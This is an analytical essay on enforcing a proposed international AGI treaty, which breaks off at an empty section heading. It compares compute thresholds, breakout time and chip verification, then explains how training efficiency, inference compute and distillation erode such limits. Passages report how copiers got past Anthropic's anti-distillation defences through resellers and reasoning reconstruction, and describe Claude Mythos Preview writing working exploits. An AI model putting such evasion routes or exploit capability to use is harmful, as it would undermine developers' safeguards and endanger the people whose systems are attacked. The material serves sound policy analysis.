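# Disruptions that could undermine enforcement of an international AGI agreement

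## What enforcing an AGI agreement would involve

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at human level or above across nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI substantially smarter than humans at all of them. In 2025 several groups of researchers published draft international agreements that would halt or limit the development of one or both, mainly because they doubt that anyone could control the result. No state has adopted any of these drafts. To enforce one, the parties would need ways to check whether the others are complying (verification) and to prevent, stop or punish violations. Both would depend largely on controlling the specialised chips that companies use to train AI.

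### Why the drafts control chips

Progress in AI has come from better algorithms and from more computing power used for training. Algorithms are hard to police because they spread as files and as knowledge in people's heads. Computing power requires chips, which are physical goods, and a leading developer needs thousands of them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that few firms can make these chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips used in them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a type of lithography machine needed to fabricate those logic chips. China is developing its own supply chain, but for now inspectors could monitor most of the world's new supply of AI chips by watching a handful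 of plants.

Scher and colleagues base their limits on computation because nobody can predict with confidence what a model will be able to do before it is trained. They would prefer to limit capabilities, which would be more direct. They measure the size of a training run by the total number of FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, it uses. They measure hardware in H100-equivalents, each of which is an amount of computing hardware equal in performance to one Nvidia H100 chip. A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which an agreement requires monitoring of a training run or forbids it.

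### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Their November 2025 draft explicitly prohibits superintelligence, but its limits would take effect well before that point because Scher and colleagues want to stop progress short of an AGI that could automate AI research.

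The training rules have three bands. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train freely. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must open its code and data to review, use only methods on an approved list, and get written consent from US and Chinese inspectors on site. The draft forbids training above 10^24 FLOP. This ceiling is low, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Many models above the ceiling already exist, and anyone can download some of them, so the draft also forbids more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model.

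Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold to fit the training limits. Under their efficiency assumptions, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could reach the monitored range (from 10^22 FLOP) in 7.3 days, but would need an impractically long two years to reach the forbidden range (from 10^24 FLOP). Governments would have 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to locate their clusters above the threshold, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of them.

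Limits on chips would achieve little if methods kept improving, because a better method extracts more capability from the same hardware. The draft agreement therefore also restricts research on methods that sharply reduce the compute a general-purpose model needs, methods for training across scattered sites, and the design of better AI chips. Work on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted. Verification would rely on interviews with researchers, auditors inside high-risk organisations, and protection for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible partly because they estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. They also concede that a few researchers pursuing a different approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to notice than a large project, which makes the research ban the least verifiable part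 of the agreement.

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body would handle daily work and could change thresholds for thirty days in an emergency. If the council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, order the violator to give up hardware or call for sanctions. The draft also allows "Protective Actions" as a last resort. A party may sabotage a project through cyber operations, seize chips or destroy a facility by military means, and the other parties promise in advance not to retaliate. A party that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice, and during that year the others may act to ensure it does not keep the means to build superintelligence.

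### Three technical tasks

*How to Catch a GPU*, a 2026 paper by Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, divides the technical side of such an agreement into three tasks. Inspectors must prevent forbidden work on chips in monitored facilities, track every new chip from the factory to such a facility, and find existing chips that have been hidden. The paper compares eight proposals and finds that most of the measures focus on chips already being monitored.

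Monitoring those chips would involve resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power use and network traffic, and rerunning declared work to check that the results match. Monitoring succeeds if no monitored facility violates the agreement. If inspectors still doubt that a facility is complying, they can have its chips switched off, which is simple when thousands of them share one building and one power supply. Inspectors would also track each new chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation. If tracking failed, the parties could halt production, since so few plants exist.

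Nobody can switch off a facility of hidden chips without knowing where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding these chips to be the first enforcement task to fail as the compute needed for a violation falls, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. The task would be most demanding at the start, since if no new chips leaked afterwards, inspectors would have to search only for those that existed when the agreement began.

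They judge the MIRI scheme technically sufficient for the other two tasks, but that judgment deserves some caution because it rests on reasoning from the scheme's parts, not on a trial. They also set aside legal and commercial obstacles and the question of how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. The fallbacks assume a cooperative host government, since one that has expelled the inspectors would control the power switch itself.

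### Where four drafts put the limit

Four of the eight proposals state a compute threshold. One is the MIRI draft. The other three, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The figures below come from the comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten. The conversions into H100s are approximate and use the chip's rated speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second.

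| Draft | Forbidden training run | Run that needs a licence or monitoring | Cluster that needs a licence or monitoring | Forbidden cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100s | none stated |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none stated | none stated | none stated |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100s) | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) |
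| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) | 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) |

The ceilings, 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, differ by a factor of a thousand. At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s would pass the lower one in a little over a day but would need more than three years to pass the higher one. A high ceiling is easier to enforce because a violator must run a large facility for a long time. But it also lets lawful developers come closer to the capability that the agreement exists to prevent, so a state that then decides to cheat starts from a more advanced position. A low ceiling keeps developers further from that capability, but it requires inspectors to monitor clusters that fit in a single room. Scher and colleagues chose the low ceiling because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins, and because they wanted a margin in case algorithms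 improve.

Miotti and Aguirre also cap the speed of a cluster, which lengthens the time it would need to reach the forbidden total. It would take a little over three years at Miotti's maximum speed and just under four months at Aguirre's.

### The timing condition

Breakout time is the time a state needs, from its decision to violate, to reach the capability that the agreement forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at the moment of detection and leave the response open. Yet a detected project keeps running until somebody stops it, so timely enforcement requires that

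time to detect + time to confirm + time to decide + time to act < breakout time.

Detection ends when another party has grounds to suspect a violation, and confirmation ends when it has evidence that governments will act on. The time to act runs until the training has stopped. Sanctions therefore take longer than the time needed to announce them, because they work only once the violator gives in or runs out of something it needs.

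An example shows how the terms interact. Its figures are illustrative assumptions, except for the deadlines, which come from the MIRI draft, and the training speed, which is the one Scher and colleagues assume. Suppose a state party has left 10,000 H100-equivalents out of its register, and the forbidden capability takes 10^26 FLOP with current methods. Preparation takes 30 days and training takes another 117, so the breakout time is 147 days.

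A foreign intelligence service becomes suspicious on day 60. Its government raises the concern, and the suspected state has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days (until day 65) to explain itself. The explanation is unconvincing, so the Executive Council spends a week agreeing on a challenge inspection (a short-notice inspection of a suspected site). The state must then grant access within 24 hours, and inspectors need two weeks, until day 87, to work out what the chips have been doing. Governments take two weeks to choose a response and three more to carry it out, and the training stops on day 122, with 25 days to spare. The draft's deadlines account for six of those 122 days, and the rest depend on intelligence work, politics and the means of coercion.

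The next table changes one thing at a time.

| Disruption | Term it changes | Assumed change | Response complete | Breakout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | day 122 | day 147 | 25 days to spare |
| Cheaper training | breakout | a third of the compute suffices | day 122 | day 69 | 53 days late |
| Sudden capability jump | breakout | a tenth of the compute suffices | day 122 | day 42 | 80 days late |
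| Smuggled chips | breakout | 20,000 chips instead of 10,000 | day 122 | day 88 | 34 days late |
| Better concealment | detect | suspicion on day 90 | day 152 | day 147 | 5 days late |
| False reports | confirm | the 27 days of confirmation run twice | day 149 | day 147 | 2 days late |
| War | confirm | inspectors wait 60 days for safe access | day 182 | day 147 | 35 days late |
| Action against the wrong party | confirm, decide, act | all three run twice | day 184 | day 147 | 37 days late |
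| Open withdrawal without notice | detect, confirm, breakout | 100,000 declared chips start at once; nothing to detect or confirm | day 35 | day 12 | 23 days late |

The margin is only 25 days, so almost any change of this size would reverse the result, and the last column is not a forecast. How the factors combine is more informative. The enforcers' delays add up, whereas the factors that shorten a breakout multiply. A violator with twice the chips and methods three times as efficient trains six times as fast, in about 20 days instead of 117, and no plausible saving in committee time makes up for that. The MIRI draft reflects this by restricting research, which keeps the breakout time from shrinking, while inspections shorten the enforcers' delays.

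Existing models make breakout time even harder to estimate. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. A violator who starts from one of them may need far less compute than training from scratch would take, and the other parties cannot know how much less.

The council must also agree to an inspection. It acts by consensus, and its founding members, the United States and China, are the two states most able to build AGI. If either suspected the other, the suspect could refuse its consent, and there would be no deadline for a decision. The draft partly addresses this problem. Both countries run their own verification efforts, and any party may take Protective Actions on credible evidence, which the council reviews afterwards. This is fast because it doesn't require prior agreement, but it also means a government might act on evidence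 that nobody else has checked.

### Diplomacy in December 2026

None of these enforcement mechanisms exist. Neither the United States nor China has accepted a binding limit on training compute or agreed to admit the other's inspectors to its AI data centres.

After a US-China summit in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries on AI's risks and benefits, along with a channel for alerts about serious incidents, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, so the name implies no particular concern with systems smarter than humans. Before the leaders met again in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced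 models and keep human judgment in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that both agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The understanding is oral, and VOA noted that no written statement after the talks included it. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. Xi also expressed a broader wish that the two countries "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua (cited in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Even in a binding text, the understanding would govern only how armed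 forces use AI, so a state could comply fully and still train models of any size.

Rivalry over the hardware continued that week. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, and Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Trump said in a speech in Shenzhen, quoted by VOA, that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

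Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), at the London policy institute Chatham House, concluded in March that binding coordination on many aspects of AI was "close to impossible" under present conditions. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, they argue that the United States, which hosts many of the largest AI companies, sees no gain in constraining them by treaty when it could regulate them at home. They also argue that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to its training processes or to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. China's objection applies to a central part of the MIRI draft, under which inspectors would review code and data and could request copies of the model during training. Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis could break the deadlock, as the Chernobyl disaster did for nuclear safety rules, and they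 urge governments to prepare treaty texts in advance.

MIRI's researchers agree that the political will is missing but are more hopeful about where it could come from. Scher and colleagues believe that leaders would act if they and the public understood the risk of extinction. MIRI lists a crisis or near miss as one possible trigger, along with popular pressure and a better understanding of the dangers among policymakers. It proposes reaching the full agreement in stages, starting with joint commitments and official channels, then testing verification, and only then setting binding limits. The disagreement is therefore a narrow one about whether persuasion can be enough or something must go badly wrong first. The diplomacy of autumn 2026 gives MIRI's view some support, because the two governments agreed to an official channel, which is one of the early steps MIRI proposes. But nothing they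 have agreed to addresses either of the objections that Wilkinson and colleagues describe. Leaders have also heard many warnings already, and it remains a conjecture that understanding the risk would lead them to act.

How and when governments reach an agreement also affects whether anyone could enforce it. Each year of delay adds to the stock of chips that inspectors would have to find and gives a violator better methods to use. If governments concluded an agreement in haste after a disaster, violations would take longer to detect and breakout would take less time than if they adopted the same text today.

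## How a limit on training compute goes out of date

A compute threshold is a fixed number of FLOP, but the training compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling as developers find better methods and data. Developers can also improve a model's performance without more training by letting it compute for longer each time someone uses it. Or they can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, which takes far less compute than training the stronger one did. A state could use any of these routes to reach a forbidden capability without a forbidden training run, and inspectors would find no violation at any declared facility.

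### How fast training gets cheaper

Researchers express algorithmic progress (improvement in methods and data) as a yearly factor. At 3x a year, a capability that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 3 × 10^24 in one year and 10^24, the ceiling in the MIRI draft, in two years.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, arrived at the figure of 3x. They started from a known scaling law:

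L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is a model's error in predicting text, N is its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and D is the amount of text it was trained on. E is the error that remains however large N and D are, and the other letters are constants. To account for change over time, the researchers replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially. A model from 2023 then behaves like a larger model from 2013 trained on more text, and the growth rates that best fit the data show how much compute the better methods saved. The data run from 2012 to 2023 and cover only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. With updated data, the 95 per cent interval runs from 1.5x to 64x.

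Prediction error is a poor guide to what a model can do, and individual tests of ability stop being useful once most models pass them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. They assumed that the score of model m on test b follows an S-shaped curve σ:

score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the test's difficulty, and α_b sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. Because many models took several of the same tests, all the models can be placed on one scale, including those that never took the same test. Capability is then split into the contributions of compute and methods, C = k log F + q, where F is training compute and q is the quality of the methods. Models from one family share most of their methods and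 differ mainly in size, so comparing them gives k. If q then rises by Δq in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δq/k).

The main result is 6x a year, with intervals that range from 2x to 50x across model families. Much of that width comes from k, which appears in an exponent, so a modest error in k changes the result a great deal. The k in the main analysis is based on only twelve models, all from Meta's Llama series.

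Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, got much higher numbers with a simpler method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of thirteen capability levels on an index that averages ten tests, he listed the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the level with less training compute than any before them. The slope of a line through those models is the rate of progress at that level. The median rate is 16x a year, which means the required compute halves every 2.9 months, and a weighted average gives about 60x a year.

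### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement arises because Scher measured how quickly others catch up with a capability that somebody has already reached. Followers know that the thing can be done, and they can use the leading model to write training material for a smaller one, which is a form of distillation. Ho and colleagues wanted to measure the progress that advances the frontier, so they tried to exclude distilled models. Scher's estimate also includes some of the gains from post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's behaviour. The 3x figure omits those gains.

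Other differences probably inflate his result. He scored each model at its highest reasoning setting but didn't count the compute it used while reasoning, so some of the apparent reduction in training compute is compute that moved from training to reasoning. Newer developers may also have tuned their models to the tests. A critic in the comments objected that two unusually wasteful models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, accounted for the result. Scher reran the analysis without them and got 16x and 44x, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic's other objection still holds: the slopes at individual levels range from 2x to almost 30,000x, which is hard to reconcile with a reliable method. Scher's overall estimate is 20x, with an 80 per cent interval from 2x to 200x.

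Anson Ho, who worked on the first two estimates, reviewed the whole literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and called the evidence "pretty shoddy". One of his papers assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, which is false. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, showed him that because of this assumption alone, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than he had estimated. Ho's best guess is still 10x a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2x to 50x. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists several sources that agree on 3x or 4x, but the agreement is weaker than it looks, because one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another measures the price of running models, not of training them.

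Which estimate to use for an agreement depends on whether anyone has built a model with the forbidden capability by the time governments sign. If someone has, a violator needs to catch up, and the higher estimates apply. If nobody has, the violator has to do something new, and the lower estimates are the better guide.

### What the rates do to a cluster

If a capability needs N₀ chips today and the number needed falls by a factor of r each year, N₁ chips will suffice after log(N₀/N₁) / log r years. The table starts from 100,000 H100-equivalents and assumes that the type of chip and the length of the training run stay the same.

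| Yearly factor | Until 10,000 suffice | Until 1,000 suffice | Until 16 suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 8.0 years |
| 6x | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 16x | 10 months | 1.7 years | 3.2 years |
| 60x | 7 months | 1.1 years | 2.1 years |

The first column matters most to inspectors, because data centres become much harder to find below roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The last column gives the size at which the MIRI draft stops requiring disclosure of where the chips are. Even at the slowest rate, a project that now needs one of the world's larger data centres would fit within that size in eight years, and the draft is meant to last for decades.

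The same drift could bring an existing model under the draft's training limits. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, nearly four times the ceiling. If the compute needed fell by 3x a year, a developer could train an equally capable model below the ceiling after 15 months. At 16x a year, it would take six months. The training would fall below 10^22 FLOP, where it needs no permission, after 5.4 years at the slower rate or 2.1 years at the faster one. Scher predicted that the compute needed would fall to about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP in one year. His critic, when asked for a number, said 3 × 10^23. Although they disagreed about method, both expected that within a year the draft would only monitor the training of an equivalent model, rather than forbid it.

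The parties can plan for a steady decline in the compute needed, but might not be able to plan for a sudden drop caused by a single invention. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by an estimated 7.2x, equal to about two years of progress at the historical rate. A comparable discovery would immediately reduce the 100,000 chips in the table to 14,000, and Scher and colleagues worry that other governments would have little warning.

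Small experiments can understate how much such a discovery would help at larger scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, compares a modern transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Testing only at the smaller size would have underestimated its advantage at the larger one by a factor of about four, and the gap seems to widen further with scale. A regulator who saw a new method in a permitted small run could therefore judge it harmless and underestimate how much it would help a violator with a large cluster.

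### More compute when the model runs

Since OpenAI introduced its o-series in late 2024, developers have built reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. More steps take more computation and usually give better results on hard problems. On the index that Scher used, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50 with reasoning on and 41 with it off. Ho and a co-author estimate that the first reasoning models improved on science and mathematics tests by about as much as they would have with ten times the training compute.

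A limit on training compute counts hardly any of the compute used to run a model. The MIRI draft defines a training run as a process that changes a model's parameters, and its list of restricted methods expressly excludes techniques that don't change them, such as better prompting. Anyone may therefore run a permitted model on a problem for as long as they like, or run thousands of copies of it.

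The operator must pay for that computation at every use, whereas training is a single expense. Scher thinks this gives very little protection, because a determined user can afford the bill. He cites an experiment in which language models produced working software exploits for about $24 each. His critic replied that the cost still matters for tasks at the edge of what models can do. The cost is falling in any case. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, and they attribute a factor of about 3 to better algorithms.

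Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by running, an agreement has to control its use as well as its training, and that this would take more invasive measures than their draft contains. Use is also much harder to check than training. Inspectors can tell training from ordinary use by the traffic between chips, and one proposed safeguard is to connect chips with cables too slow for training. But a reasoning model could still run on chips connected this way. Inspectors would have to read what people asked of it to know whether it was doing forbidden work, such as designing a better AI.

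The draft allows this because in August 2025 it was not obvious that running existing models could advance superintelligence. This assumption goes out of date faster than the draft's other technical assumptions. Developers have since put much of their effort into models that write and test software by themselves, and AI research is largely software work. Once permitted models can do that research well, a facility that runs them can make the training rules obsolete without breaking any.

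### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions, records the answers and, where possible, the reasoning, and trains a smaller model to imitate them. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original model's performance with 3 per cent of the compute used to train the original.

Part of the saving is only apparent, because the usual count includes the compute used to train the small model but not the compute used to build the large one. A treaty could make the same mistake. On a plain reading, the MIRI draft's definition of a training run also leaves out the compute that the large model uses to write the examples. The draft does list data generation among the methods that need approval, so inspectors could object to it in a monitored run, but they would not see it in a run below 10^22 FLOP.

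A company that offers its model only over the internet can watch for distillation and block the accounts involved. It can't do this once it publishes the weights, because anyone can then download the model and query it privately without limit. They can also copy the exact probabilities the model gives to each possible next word, which give a student model more information than the words alone. Most of the leading Chinese developers publish their best models, according to the charity 80,000 Hours, and no later agreement can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

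DeepSeek brought the issue to public attention in January 2025, when it released a reasoning model close to OpenAI's o1, which was only months old and had taken more compute to train. The evidence for later campaigns is clearer. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Chinese companies had exchanged about 16 million messages with its Claude models to extract their abilities. About 13 million of those came from MiniMax, which focused on programming. In September, Anthropic attributed another 151 million exchanges over three months to Alibaba. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but it can see its own logs.

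In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese models trail American ones by six to seven months, and would trail by 13 to 14 if their makers could not follow American work. The first figure comes from Epoch AI, which compares the release dates of models with similar test results. The second builds on work by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Leading US laboratories have about sixteen times the compute of their Chinese rivals, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, based on the historical relation between compute and capability. The institute then used evidence such as DeepSeek's own distillation experiments to estimate that copying shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. 80,000 Hours, drawing on the same work, equates this with giving the Chinese companies four times as many chips. The two estimates are consistent if the lead grows with the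 logarithm of compute, because a fourfold increase would then halve the lead that comes from a sixteenfold advantage.

The essay uses the cycling term "drafting" because followers gain from more than distillation. They can also read about techniques that others have shown to work, buy the same training data months later at a fraction of the price, or steal from the leaders.

The calculation predicts a lag of 13 months, but the observed lag is under seven. Attributing most of the difference to imitation is the weak step, because any other Chinese advantage could also explain it. Nathan Lambert, whom Epoch AI cites, has argued that distillation is only part of the explanation. ChinaTalk considers whether scarcity has made Chinese engineers more efficient, but rejects this because laboratories with more chips can run more experiments and Chinese inventions spread to the United States too. That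 reasoning is plausible, but it rests on what one would expect to happen rather than on data, and there is little direct evidence on distillation. The seven-month figure is also uncertain, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for a while. The essay's allowance for this would add two months to the lead.

To make their models harder to copy, Anthropic and OpenAI now hide the models' full reasoning and try to detect systematic copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this cut the data copiers obtain by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says its testers' success in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. But resellers offer access through foreign accounts, and researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. When a model writes software on a customer's computer, the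 customer still sees every step.

An agreement that stopped frontier development would do more against distillation than any of these defences, because a student model gains little from a teacher it has already matched. ChinaTalk argues similarly that if US companies alone held back new models for six months, their Chinese followers would lose about six months of material. Distillation could still bring many more states up to the level of the best model already in circulation. Whether that is tolerable depends on how capable that model is when the agreement takes effect.

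### Lower thresholds and capability tests

Koopmanschap and Barten say that the threshold must fall along with the compute requirement if it is to keep covering the same capabilities. A schedule written into the treaty would save the parties from renegotiating the threshold every year, but somebody has to choose the rate. If the schedule assumed that the requirement fell 3x a year and it actually fell 16x, the threshold would be 28 times too high after two years. The opposite error would make the threshold 28 times too low and outlaw harmless work.

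The schedule also couldn't continue for long. To keep pace with progress of 3x a year, the MIRI draft's unmonitored allowance of 16 H100s would have to shrink to a single chip in two and a half years. With progress of 16x a year, it would have to shrink that far in one year. After that, the agreement would have to cover ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

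The draft agreement contains no schedule for changing the limit. Its technical body would instead test models trained in the monitored band and propose changes as results came in, which works better than a fixed schedule when the rate of efficiency gains is unknown. However, either the United States or China can block a lasting change, and a government whose companies had just found a more efficient method would have a strong reason to do so.

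A limit on capability would not go out of date in this way. A treaty could in principle forbid models above an agreed score on a scale like the one Ho and colleagues built, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. But nobody can score a model until it exists, and by then the violation has happened. A single score also hides uneven abilities. Claude models do better at programming, and worse at a test involving images, than their scores imply. The score also changes with the model's reasoning setting. A compute limit is cruder but easier to apply. Scher and colleagues compare it with the 150-kiloton cap that the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 put on underground nuclear tests, where a simple number left less to argue about.

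Capability tests are more useful as a trigger for revising the threshold. If a model trained with 10^23 FLOP performs as well as models that used to require more compute, the parties know that the threshold is out of date. This works for methods that developers use openly, but if a state kept its best method for a covert project, inspectors would not learn of it from these tests.

### Restricting research

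Both remedies respond to progress only after it has happened, so Scher and colleagues want to slow the progress itself. They argue that the steady decline in the compute needed would eventually make consumer hardware dangerous, and that a sudden invention could outpace inspectors before anyone adjusted the limit. They add that an entirely different approach to AI might succeed with far less compute than today's methods, in which case controlling chips would achieve very little.

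Under the draft, an international office would sort sensitive research into work that may continue under observation and work that is banned. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish banned work, and each would need an agency to penalise it and a secure channel for researchers to report sensitive findings they make by accident. The rule that monitored training runs may use only approved methods would also help with enforcement, because an unfamiliar technique in the code would be evidence of restricted research.

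Even an imperfectly enforced research ban could help considerably. If it slowed progress from 6x a year to 2x, the fall from 100,000 chips to 10,000 would take 3.3 years instead of 1.3. At 1.2x, it would take more than twelve years. Nobody knows which of these rates is realistic. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the effect of research bans to future work, and the MIRI draft gives no estimate.

Critics can object first that restricting research would harm science, and Scher and colleagues concede that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. They argue that their proposed restrictions would be narrow and do negligible harm outside AI, but admit that they might have to be fairly broad within AI.

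The evidence on what drives progress makes a narrow ban less plausible. Epoch AI concludes that much of the measured gain probably comes from better training data, and the draft counts selecting and generating data among its methods. But preparing data is a large business, in which one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. A firm that collects worked problems for a diagnostic tool does much the same thing as one that collects them for a general model. A narrow ban would have to exempt this business, and so might miss the main source of progress.

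Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian state could abuse the power to track and question researchers, but they argue that the present race is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. They also note that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict what physicists publish, and they suggest safeguards such as narrow powers and multilateral oversight. The comparison with the race will persuade only those who think superintelligence is close and that somebody could control it. The nuclear precedent is also shaky. American law treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone creates it, but the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. The government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that had planned to publish the principle of the hydrogen bomb.

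The hardest objection to answer is that nobody could check whether people were obeying such a ban. Scher and colleagues think perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier development, which is few enough to keep in touch with. But about 70,000 attend the leading conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. The reply is that most researchers want to obey the law and stay employed, so ending funding and publication would stop most of the work without any investigation. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international centre did for Soviet weapons scientists from 1994.

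This is persuasive about most researchers, and it would probably slow progress, since researchers build on each other's published results. It is less persuasive about a government that wants to cheat and employs researchers in secret. The analogy with nuclear weapons also fails in that case, because a bomb design is useless without enriched uranium or plutonium, whereas an efficient enough training method would run on computers that the agreement does not restrict.

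### Would progress slow by itself?

A ban on large training runs might slow algorithmic progress even if research stayed legal. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the gains between the LSTM and the modern transformer to two changes, the transformer itself and a better balance between model size and data. Both changes improve efficiency more in larger runs. Some apparent algorithmic progress may therefore come from applying these two changes at larger scales rather than from new inventions, and that part of the progress would end if runs stopped growing.

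Researchers also need large runs to find out what works. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. A commenter on the forum post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most of the celebrated algorithmic advances would never have happened without cheaper computing, because people would not have run the experiments behind them.

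There are reasons to doubt this. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments only up to 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated the result across five orders of magnitude. Ho points out that models improved over the past year or so although training compute grew little, which suggests that better data alone can produce some progress. The MIRI draft would also leave much room to experiment, since the largest run it allows without approval uses about ten thousand times as much compute as the largest run in the Gundlach study.

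Catch-up progress would probably slow the most, because there would be no new models to imitate. The estimates of 16x and 60x come from years when the leaders released a stronger model every few months, so they are a poor guide to progress after the leaders stop. Frontier progress is harder to predict. Laboratories would enter the agreement with methods they had not yet published or tried at full scale, and their staff would remember them. A violator could use those methods for some time after the last large experiment ended.

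## Claude Mythos Preview and the problem of a sudden capability jump

A new model can also have a dangerous capability that earlier models lacked, and this can emerge with little warning. In April 2026, for example, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. No treaty applied to it, and the US government had to improvise.

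### What the model could do

An attacker who finds a flaw in software still has to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. Anthropic's earlier models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. On 7 April, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the new model could do both in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. They had repeated an experiment with known flaws in the Firefox browser, in which Claude Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

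The work needed little money or expertise. A search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and turned up a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. Engineers with no security training asked the model for a way to take over a system remotely and had a working exploit the next morning. Outsiders could check few of these claims at the time, because more than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unrepaired and Anthropic would not describe them. The company published cryptographic fingerprints of some findings so that others could verify them later.

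Anthropic did not offer the model to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven partner organisations that received access at the launch, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions more than 40 others that maintain critical software. Anthropic wanted to let defenders repair their systems before similar models became common. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later explained in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most worried by the model's ability to combine flaws into a complete attack.

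### The order of 12 June

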